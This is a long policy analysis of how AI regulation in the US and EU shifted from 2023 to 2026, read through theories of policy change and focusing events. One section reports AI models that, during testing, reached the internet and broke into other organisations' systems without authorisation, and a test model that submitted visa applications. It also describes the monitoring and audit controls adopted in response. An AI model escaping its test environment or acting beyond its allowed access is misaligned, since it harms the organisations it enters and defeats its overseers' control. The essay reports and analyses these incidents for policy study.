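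Industry pressure alone doesn't explain the turn either. European executives had campaigned against strict rules in 2023, when governments were still adding them, so companies also needed officials who were willing to listen. Even in 2025, the Senate rejected the ban on state laws, though it would have spared AI companies much compliance work.

Worries about growth were probably more important in Europe. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the EU's turn to these worries, industry pressure and fear of an American backlash. That fear had a clear source in Vance's Paris speech, where he said America "cannot and will not accept" tighter foreign rules on its technology companies. But France, Germany and Italy had tried to lighten the AI Act in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, so his administration seems to have strengthened a concern that European governments already had.

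Another possible reason for the shift is that the catastrophes people warned about in 2023 had not happened. This wasn't an anomaly in Hall's sense, because the warnings could be right without a disaster by 2025. Frontier safety frameworks also assumed that the worst dangers would come from later models. Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" is the closest any of these officials came to arguing that the predicted harms had not appeared. Their absence may still have mattered politically, since defenders of the safety-focused policy had no recent disaster to point to. That is hard to test, because events that did not occur rarely appear in documents.

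Meanwhile, the commercial stakes had grown. Mark and Morison cite surveys in which the share of organisations using AI rose from 55% to 78% in a year, and an estimate that global AI investment exceeded $252 billion in 2024. Von der Leyen told a budget conference in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. Governments mostly treated this as a reason to invest, though someone worried about dangerous models would see it as a reason for more caution.

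Most of these pressures already existed in 2023, when policy was becoming stricter. In the United States, the clearest difference in 2025 was who made the decisions.

### What stayed in force

States continued to legislate after Trump's order. California kept SB 53, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month. Congress had not passed its own law to replace the states' rules. Yadav notes that by mid-2025 its members had introduced more than a thousand AI bills without producing a federal policy on AI regulation.

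In Europe, the AI Act's first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, nine days before Vance spoke. The duties for general-purpose models followed that August, although the Commission was already promising to reduce burdens on business. The delay to the high-risk rules left the general-purpose duties in place.

Voluntary testing also continued after the change of government in Washington. The institute was renamed a centre and still had no power to make companies cooperate. For frontier models, the main loss at the federal level was the developers' duty to report.

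### New goals in old institutions

The US executive branch changed how it ranked its goals, in its actions as well as its speeches. Trump gave up information about the largest models to reduce the burden on developers, and threatened states' funding to protect the industry from their laws. The policy instruments also changed, as lawsuits and grant conditions replaced reports to the government. By Hall's definitions, this looks like a third-order change, although only in one branch of one government.

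How much policy appears to have changed depends on the starting date. Mark and Morison trace the American preference for light regulation back to 1997, when the Clinton administration wanted the private sector to lead on internet commerce. In 2020, during Trump's first term, the budget office advised agencies to consider taking no action on AI. Biden also relied largely on voluntary measures. Comparing 2020 with 2025 shows much less change than comparing late 2023 with 2025, and might make Biden's order look like the exception.

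The new ranking was also easy to reverse. Trump changed agency guidance and put his own advisers in charge, much as Thatcher had, but his policy rested on executive orders that a later president could revoke as quickly as he had revoked Biden's. In line with Oliver and Pemberton's distinction, the people in charge had adopted new ideas but had built few of them into lasting institutions. Their priorities were tested within eighteen months, when Trump signed an order on frontier models in June 2026.

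The evidence for a third-order change is much weaker in the EU. Officials gave competitiveness more prominence, but they mainly changed the AI Act's deadlines. Advice to governments also shifted outside the EU. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of Canada's AI strategy task force recalled being one of only four safety specialists among thirty members. The choice of advisers may affect later policy, but it doesn't change any rules by itself.

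The American case suggests that a government can change its priorities without an anomaly when an election brings in people who already hold different ideas. But Biden's order was less than fifteen months old, and Congress had never put it into law, so there was hardly an established paradigm to discredit. The EU's approach had a statute, dedicated regulators and decades of product safety law behind it. Similar economic pressures delayed deadlines there but left the categories and most of the duties in place.

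## How the events of 2026 brought government control over model releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, warned that it was unusually good at hacking, and tightly limited access to it. This was awkward for the Trump administration, which had spent more than a year removing rules on AI developers to protect America's lead. One of those developers had now built a model that could find weaknesses in the software of American banks, hospitals and government agencies.

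By mid-June the same administration had forced Anthropic to take its best models offline. Congress had passed no law on the release of AI models, so officials improvised with executive orders, export controls, private requests and eventually a pledge.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a review of models before release | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
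| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models | Binding on Anthropic |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 | A government request |
| 30 June | The restrictions on Anthropic end | |
| Early August | Officials reportedly finish the review framework but don't publish it | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord on safety controls | Voluntary |
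| 15 October | A White House task force adopts its charter | No new rules |
| 3 December | The companies agree on deadlines for the accord | Voluntary |

### The order of 2 June

The government already had a limited way to examine new models. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies agreed in May to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

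Officials had also drafted a stricter executive order, but Trump called off the signing on 21 May. The newsletter article *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead". The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

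Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits much of the softening to David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser who still had influence there. An unnamed source told Axios that some people had wanted the review to be mandatory. Sacks secured the shorter period and a voluntary framework. He and a White House economic official also pushed for a clause against licensing.

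The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The review is supposed to work like this:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
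2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a wait before public release. It sets no limit on how long partners may have access before the public does, so the public could wait longer than a month.

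The review covers only hacking, while developers' own frameworks usually also cover biological weapons and automated AI research. The clause Sacks wanted became section 3(c), in which Trump stated that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted the choice of the NSA, an intelligence agency, over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because the tests are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will count, and the public can't comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. Foreign developers may also be reluctant to give a model to an American spy agency.

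PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls the order's logic "structurally identical" to that of the Biden order Trump had revoked, because both aim to show the government powerful models before the public gets them. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) sees some continuity with the voluntary promises companies made to the White House in 2023. The comparison with those promises is closer, because Trump's order only invited developers to take part, while Biden's required them to report their safety tests.

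### Eighteen days of export controls

The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, ten days after the order. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the letter as an "is-informed letter", which notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic would need a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models, even a foreign employee in the United States. Mayer Brown describes the government's application of export controls to AI models, and to providing access to them, as unprecedented.

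Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public that same week. The rule was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. An Associated Press story, carried by Broadband Breakfast as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the rule the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

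The government did not publish the letter (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*), but an official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic said officials had cited national security without giving it specific details of their concern (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026).

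Anthropic disagreed with the decision, but in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said officials should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. Over the next two weeks, the department allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, and the company worked with the government to strengthen the models' security. The controls ended on 30 June.

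The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that favours leaving digital technology mostly to markets, wrote that the Commerce Department had done "exactly what the EO promised not to do". On a strict reading, however, Section 3(c) of the executive order limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The department could therefore rely on export law without breaching the order. This is unlikely to have reassured developers, since the department had shown it could still take a product off the market.

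### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The controls on Anthropic were still in force on 26 June, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release the model widely that day, but it wrote that the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company released the model widely the next day.

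OpenAI lost only 13 days. But officials were influencing the timing of releases before they had finished writing the framework for reviewing models, which was not due until 1 August.

On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington to review the current draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part, without giving a clear reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected that a country can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

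There is an obvious reason to keep the tests secret, since a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models specifically to pass. Secrecy about the review procedure is much harder to justify, because the public could know how long a review may take, who decides and how a company can challenge the decision without learning anything about the tasks.

### Models that entered outside systems

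Meanwhile, a different kind of problem had appeared, as AI models broke into other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Meta had also disclosed an incident. The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had also got into three companies' systems.

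Nobody had asked the models to attack these organisations, whereas the June order was designed to stop criminals or foreign governments from misusing a released model. A review before release can't prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

Companies responded first. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes that followed, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training and a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Both pauses interrupted valuable work, but OpenAI decided when each began and when it had done enough to resume.

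Outside evaluators also gained better access to AI companies. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An evaluator inside a company may notice a problem during training, well before a government review would begin. But the evaluators can't order anyone to stop, and they are there because the company agreed to it.

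Authorities outside the White House turned to existing law. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on the 4th that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. These would be an early use of the powers over general-purpose models that the Commission gained in August. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover the tests because it exempts research.

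California and the Commission are both responding to harm that has already happened, under published laws. A company can challenge either a lawsuit or a Commission fine in court. American officials had used a faster method in June, with far fewer of these protections.

### The accord and the SI Force

Washington responded to the testing incidents mainly with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is slightly misleading, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

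The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them as well; and
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems are fixed.

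The accord's controls apply during training, which covers the gap in the June order. But the accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

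Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its heads are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, is the chair, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

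The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third subject could include models that act against their developers' wishes, which the June order left out.

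The task force has so far mainly gathered information and put pressure on companies. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards.

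The SI Force has no reported legal powers of its own, though its members have some through their regular jobs. The FTC, for example, can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that breaks a public promise might face legal consequences. Nobody has reported a plan to use the FTC's power this way.

On 3 December the companies agreed to dates for the accord, which is still nonbinding according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House list in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) includes SpaceX where September's reports had named xAI, which Elon Musk also runs.

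| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to have a board committee check compliance |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, but it has no deadline for completing an audit. The auditor may also have little to measure the company against at first, since the minimum standards are not due until a month later and are internal to each company. Anthropic and OpenAI may already comply, because the accord accepts an "evaluator" and both have given outside evaluators access.

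The accord also lacks rules for the auditors. An auditor warned in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careful audit firms need protection from competitors that charge less for bad work. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has some reason to prefer a lenient one. Unlike Ball's plan for private certifiers, the accord gives nobody the power to disqualify a bad auditor.

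### Why critics call it licensing

In a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it may sell something. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the political left, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration had built the equivalent by August. It accepts that no single step amounted to licensing, but argues that the controls on Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer, so a later "request" was no longer really voluntary.

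The order of events supports this. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch two weeks after Anthropic lost its market, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, and waited for approval before going further. But OpenAI described the limited launch as part of its ongoing work with the government, and it may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Only people inside the company know how much the threat mattered.

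The arrangement differs from an ordinary licensing system in several ways, mostly to the disadvantage of developers:

| | A typical licensing law | Frontier models in the summer of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute that specifies who needs a licence | Export law for Anthropic, requests and a voluntary framework for others |
| Criteria | Published, often after public comment | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |
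| Who decides | A named regulator | The NSA director decides which models count, but it is unclear who approves a launch |
| If the answer is no | Written reasons and a right of appeal | No known appeal |

Critics from quite different camps have made this complaint. The Internet Governance Project reports the argument that no leading developer could realistically ignore the review, and that business customers might refuse to buy a model that had not passed it. In June, Ropes & Gray, which advises companies and was not campaigning, similarly warned that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become standards that everyone is expected to meet.

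But these critics want different things. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with disclosure and court review. The Internet Governance Project doubts that AI needs such special controls at all. McGuire objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary. They agree that the arrangement is bad, but citing them together in support of a particular alternative would misrepresent at least one of them.

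The objection about legal authority is strongest for the requests and the framework. Congress has never required developers to get approval before releasing a model. Export controls have a basis in law, but the government had not used them this way before, and outsiders can't assess its reasoning without seeing the letter.

The danger of political abuse is partly hypothetical. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model as a "trusted partner" and denying it to the Democrats, but there is no evidence that this has happened. The government's treatment of Anthropic gives more immediate grounds for suspicion. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February and was trying to label it a "supply chain risk", and one of the department's undersecretaries is now a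 vice chair of the SI Force. The Center opposes Trump on most subjects, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Because the letter is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the action was a security decision or a reprisal.

The administration says it has not changed course. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, calls Trump the most "forward leaning" president on innovation in American history and lists his repeal of Biden's policies among his achievements. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that in September Vice President Vance was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies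 instead of regulating them.

"De facto licensing" seems to fairly describe June and early July, when one developer needed a licence and another waited for permission. It is less clear that the term fits the months since. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government a new cybersecurity model before release, but this may have been ordinary cooperation. The September accord has no provision for approving releases. The secrecy makes it hard to know whether officials still decide launch dates, and this uncertainty is a large part of what critics object to.

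### The episode in Hall's terms

Mythos was a shock but not quite an anomaly. The administration had already planned to test frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks. A model that could help attackers was therefore the kind of danger officials had anticipated under the existing approach, even if they had expected it later or from a rival.

The testing incidents fit the definition better. The 2025 policy treated AI mainly as a contest in which adversaries might steal American technology or use AI against the country. In these incidents, American companies' models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, with no adversary involved, and greater American capability made the problem worse. Developers had considered the risk of models escaping human control in their frameworks, but federal policy offered little for dealing with it.

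The government responded more forcefully to the danger that already fit its policy. It took Anthropic's models off the market because foreigners might misuse them, but when models from several companies broke into outside systems, it only asked the companies to sign a pledge. One explanation is that officials had export controls and an intelligence agency ready for a foreign threat, and nothing comparable for a model that misbehaves on its own. Another is that restricting one company is much easier politically than restricting the whole industry. Both may be true, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

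The existing paradigm was clearly being stretched. Trump opened the June order by praising the refusal to burden developers with rules, then gave security agencies a role before models reached customers. The Internet Governance Project calls the order "schizophrenic" because it tries to combine the story that AI is too dangerous to release unchecked with the story that the country has to develop it faster than China. Officials also turned export controls, a tool for the race with China, to a new purpose, which scholars of gradual change would call conversion.

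The process seems to have stalled at the question of blame, because the SI Force's leaders blamed the companies and not the policy. They had some reason to do so. Basu recounts that on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report could be read as evidence against leaving safety to companies, but the administration responded by having the companies promise to handle it better.

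Authority moved mostly between agencies. In May the Commerce Department's testing centre was to lead the evaluation of new models. The June order let the NSA director decide which models count and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, and in October the director of national intelligence took charge of the task force. This is closer to what happened in 1977, when the British prime minister turned from the Treasury to the Bank of England, than to the 1979 election. Trump still made the final decisions, and Sacks, who had opposed stricter rules, still influenced them. Outside experts who wanted stronger controls, including Amodei, were present for the accord but got little of what they had asked for.

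Very little of this has become permanent. The next president could revoke the order, and the task force's 120 days will soon run out. Like Heath in 1972, officials also lacked a worked-out alternative. They applied the export controls before their own review existed and dropped them after 18 days.

### A new tool for the race

The best argument that goals changed is the federal government's treatment of Anthropic. In June the government kept a profitable model off the market over its developer's objections, putting security ahead of an American company's sales and its users' convenience. California and New York had left the power to do this out of their laws.

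However, Trump had already named security as an aim in January 2025, and the June order's goals still included "global AI dominance". Officials also defined security narrowly, as protection from hackers and foreign access. They gave less priority to discrimination and to harm that models cause without anyone misusing them.

The other decisions of 2026 mostly favoured speed. Trump rejected the 90-day review because it might slow the country down, and OpenAI's partial delay lasted less than two weeks. After the testing incidents, Trump chose self-regulation. Competition from China probably strengthened that preference. In the summer, the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI released powerful models that anyone could download, and American businesses could turn to these if Washington delayed models from American suppliers.

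This looks like a second-order change by Hall's definitions. The government gained a new instrument, review before release, and found a new use for an old one, while its main goal stayed the same. Even this classification depends on when the study ends. A coder who stopped on 20 June would record a binding restriction on the country's most advanced models, while one who stopped in December would record a voluntary review, a pledge and a task force.

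## Which kinds of events have changed AI policy

AI policy has changed after different kinds of events. The European Commission began to legislate after a change of leadership, and Trump changed American priorities after winning an election. Officials also responded to new products, ChatGPT and Mythos, more because of their capabilities than because of anything they had done. Some AI systems that badly hurt people led only to narrow new rules.

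### Focusing events

Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event", used it for a disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland wanted something easier to measure. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, his "potential focusing event" has to meet four conditions:

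- It is sudden and relatively rare.
- It causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community.
- Policymakers and the public learn about it at almost the same time.

Birkland calls such events "potential focusing events" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he writes that he looks for effects over the following two years.

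An event can get a lot of attention without changing policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law, while the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results. Birkland attributes the difference partly to the spill's highly visible damage and partly to how polarised nuclear politics already was. School shootings also get attention but rarely change policy, because rival groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which policy windows tended to open as experience accumulated rather than after a single event.

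A government may pass many laws after a crisis without learning much from it. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, tested COVID-19 against Birkland's definition of a focusing event and found that it clearly met only the condition about harm. The pandemic still dominated the agenda of Congress, which passed eleven related laws between March and August 2020. Most of these paid for relief or made existing programmes more flexible, and none tried to prevent another pandemic. The study came out in early 2021, so it could not capture any lessons Congress drew later.

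Among AI events, the 2018 death of a pedestrian in an Uber self-driving test best fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, it had an identifiable victim, and officials and the public heard about it almost at once, but it changed very little. ChatGPT fits the definition poorly because its possible harms were spread over many uses and had no obvious group of victims. It fits Kingdon's looser idea of a symbol much better, and *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (2024) treats generative AI as a focusing event.

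Birkland has since changed his theory, and now thinks that large events become symbols that each side interprets to suit its goals. In September 2026, for example, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic led to new calls for AI reform, while David Sacks, the former White House adviser, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

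### Chatham House's four factors

In their March 2026 paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues looked at why some crises lead to lasting rules. They identified four factors:

- Framing affects how large a response people will accept. An isolated failure calls for a repair, while a threat to everyone may justify exceptional measures.
- Someone needs authority that others accept as legitimate. If people dispute who is in charge, the response breaks up or stalls.
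- Institutional routes, such as laws, international forums and emergency procedures, should already exist. Crises speed up their use but rarely create them.
- The main actors' incentives have to align well enough for the reform to outlast the crisis.

They drew these factors from interviews, earlier research and three cases outside AI. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the large economies suffered similar harm at the same time, and central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and powers to act. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation, and regulators agreed on stricter international capital rules, known as Basel III. Governments also created the Financial Stability Board, which still monitors the financial system. Poorer countries had little say in these reforms, though the crisis hurt them too.

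The second case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, relying on a new but technically respected cybersecurity agency. Little new international governance followed, because no international body had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

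COVID-19 did far more harm, with more than seven million officially recorded deaths and estimates of excess deaths ranging from 19.2 to 36.3 million. Yet Chatham House finds few lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats. Governments disputed the origins of the virus, experts became politically controversial, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice. The Option Space, a newsletter that reviewed past "warning shots", lists similar conditions for international agreements, including clear evidence of the cause and a ready solution.

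The four factors are plausible, but three cases are too few to show which matters most. Two of the factors, legitimate authority and aligned incentives, are also hard to judge in advance, and observers may see them in hindsight only because they know the reform succeeded. Chatham House also focused mainly on international coordination, while most AI rules so far have come from individual governments and the EU.

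### The 2008 crisis as a test

Chatham House treats the 2008 financial crisis as its best example of a crisis that led to reform. Blyth sees it as the crisis that should have produced a third-order change and did not. Both can be right, because they looked at different parts of economic policy and asked different questions.

Chatham House asked whether governments had built new financial regulations and regulatory institutions that lasted. Blyth studied the economic ideas behind policy as a whole. In a passage that emptywheel quotes, he argued that the locus of authority "did not shift despite the facts". The economists and institutions that had shaped policy before the crash were still the ones judging what it meant.

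*Varieties of Economic Crisis, Varieties of Ideational Change* (Baker 2015) applied Hall's orders of change to both fields. Before the crash, regulators largely assumed that market prices were reliable, so they concentrated on whether each bank managed its own risks well. Afterwards they accepted that investors follow one another and that markets can make booms and busts worse. They began to regulate the financial system as a whole (macroprudential regulation), for example by planning to make banks hold more capital during a boom. Baker counts this as a third-order change.

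The new ideas spread quickly. In April 2008 an international group of regulators was still recommending more transparency and better risk management by banks. A year later the G20 governments called for macroprudential regulation. Staff at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had been developing the approach since the early 2000s. A Bank of England official told Baker that when the crisis came, "we already had the ideas in our knap sack". A team there had worked on the approach since 2004 but kept quiet because few people would have listened.

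| | Financial regulation | Monetary and fiscal policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the crash seemed to show | Regulators had misunderstood markets | Several possible causes, each needing a long explanation |
| Who had to be convinced | A small network of experts | Parties, voters, finance ministries and central banks |
| Alternative | Ready before the crash | None with broad political support |
| What changed | Ideas first, then tools | New tools, such as large-scale bond purchases, for mostly unchanged goals |

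Institutional interests also played a part. The Bank of England gained new powers from the idea that markets are unstable, but its control of interest rates rested on the older assumption that markets are mostly efficient. It therefore had a reason to change its mind about regulation but not about monetary policy. In a 2011 speech, its deputy governor recommended treating markets as unstable when regulating them and as mostly efficient when setting interest rates.

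Other scholars are similarly divided over whether policy paradigms changed. Hodson and Mabbett (2009) found no fundamental reordering of British economic policy, and *Of paradigms and power* describes the dominant ideas as weakened but largely intact. In *The New Technocracy*, Blenk disagrees with Blyth and argues that the paradigm of financial policymaking did change.

A third-order change also requires new tools and settings, so Baker's label needs qualifying. Britain created a committee with power to raise banks' capital requirements, but banks that accepted the new approach in principle worked to slow and weaken the details. Baker thought this might still prevent a full paradigm shift.

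A government could also change its AI policy only in part. It might accept a completely new explanation of how models become dangerous and still put growth ahead of safety whenever the two conflict.

### Nine events compared

The table covers the main triggers in AI policy since 2018, along with some events that changed little. The last column gives the highest order of change that followed within a year, whether or not the event was its only cause. These classifications are interpretations. Two rows are political events, which neither Birkland's definition nor Chatham House's factors were designed to cover.

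| Event | Harm | Contradicted the ruling paradigm? | Main interpreters | Alternative ready? | Highest order of change within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian, March 2018 | One death | No | Police, prosecutors and crash investigators | No | First at most |
| New European Commission, December 2019 | None | No | The Commission | Yes, product safety law | None; it proposed the AI Act after almost 17 months |
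| Dutch government falls over childcare benefits, January 2021 | Tens of thousands of families | No | Parliament and the data protection authority | Partly | Second, but voluntary |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | No single visible harm | Yes, in the EU | Legislators, developers and researchers | Partly | Second |
| First major suit over a chatbot and a teenager's death, October 2024 | One death, with the cause in dispute | No | Parents, courts and state legislators | Partly | Second, for one kind of product |
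| Trump's election, November 2024 | None | No | The new administration | Yes, in the party platform | Third, in the US executive branch only |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model, January 2025 | Losses for investors | No | Investors and officials | Yes, already under way | None clearly due to it |
| Mythos, April 2026 | None known at the time | Mostly no | Anthropic and US officials | Partly | Second so far |
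| Models break into outside systems, July–September 2026 | Break-ins at several organisations | Yes, in the US | Developers, evaluators and the White House | No | Second so far, but voluntary |

The only third-order change followed an election, not a crisis. Trump and the new Commission both had an alternative ready. Trump could act through agencies he controlled, but the Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so its law took years.

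### Harms that led to narrower responses

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path. The human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been watching a show on her phone.

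Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days after the crash. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, and the car's operator eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety culture, but their report took 20 months. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017, but it expired without a vote in the full Senate. Federal regulators did not order companies to report crashes involving automated driving until June 2021.

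The existing approach to road safety could easily explain the crash as a driver's failure to pay attention. It would have been harder to explain without an operator in the car.

The Dutch scandal was much larger. Over many years, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded that they repay the benefits, which pushed many families into serious debt. Among other tools, it used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. After a parliamentary committee described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, the government resigned in January 2021. The same four parties formed the next government, under the same prime minister.

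Besides the algorithm, strict benefit laws, hostile officials and courts that sided with those officials had also harmed the parents, so Dutch politicians had good reason to treat the affair as a failure of the state more than of AI. Discrimination was already illegal, and the data protection authority used existing law to fine the tax authority €2.75 million. In July 2021 the government published a method for public bodies to assess an algorithm's effects on human rights, and in December 2022 it launched a public register of government algorithms.

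The scandal also added little to the EU's risk categories. The Commission's April 2021 proposal already listed systems that decide who can receive public benefits as high-risk. Campaigners later cited the Dutch case when they called for public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such systems. The final Act includes this duty, so the case may have strengthened the rules for an existing category.

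In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with different personalities, arguing that its product had contributed to her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. The company contested the claims, and a federal judge allowed most of them to proceed in May 2025. Parents of other children brought similar suits, including one against OpenAI.

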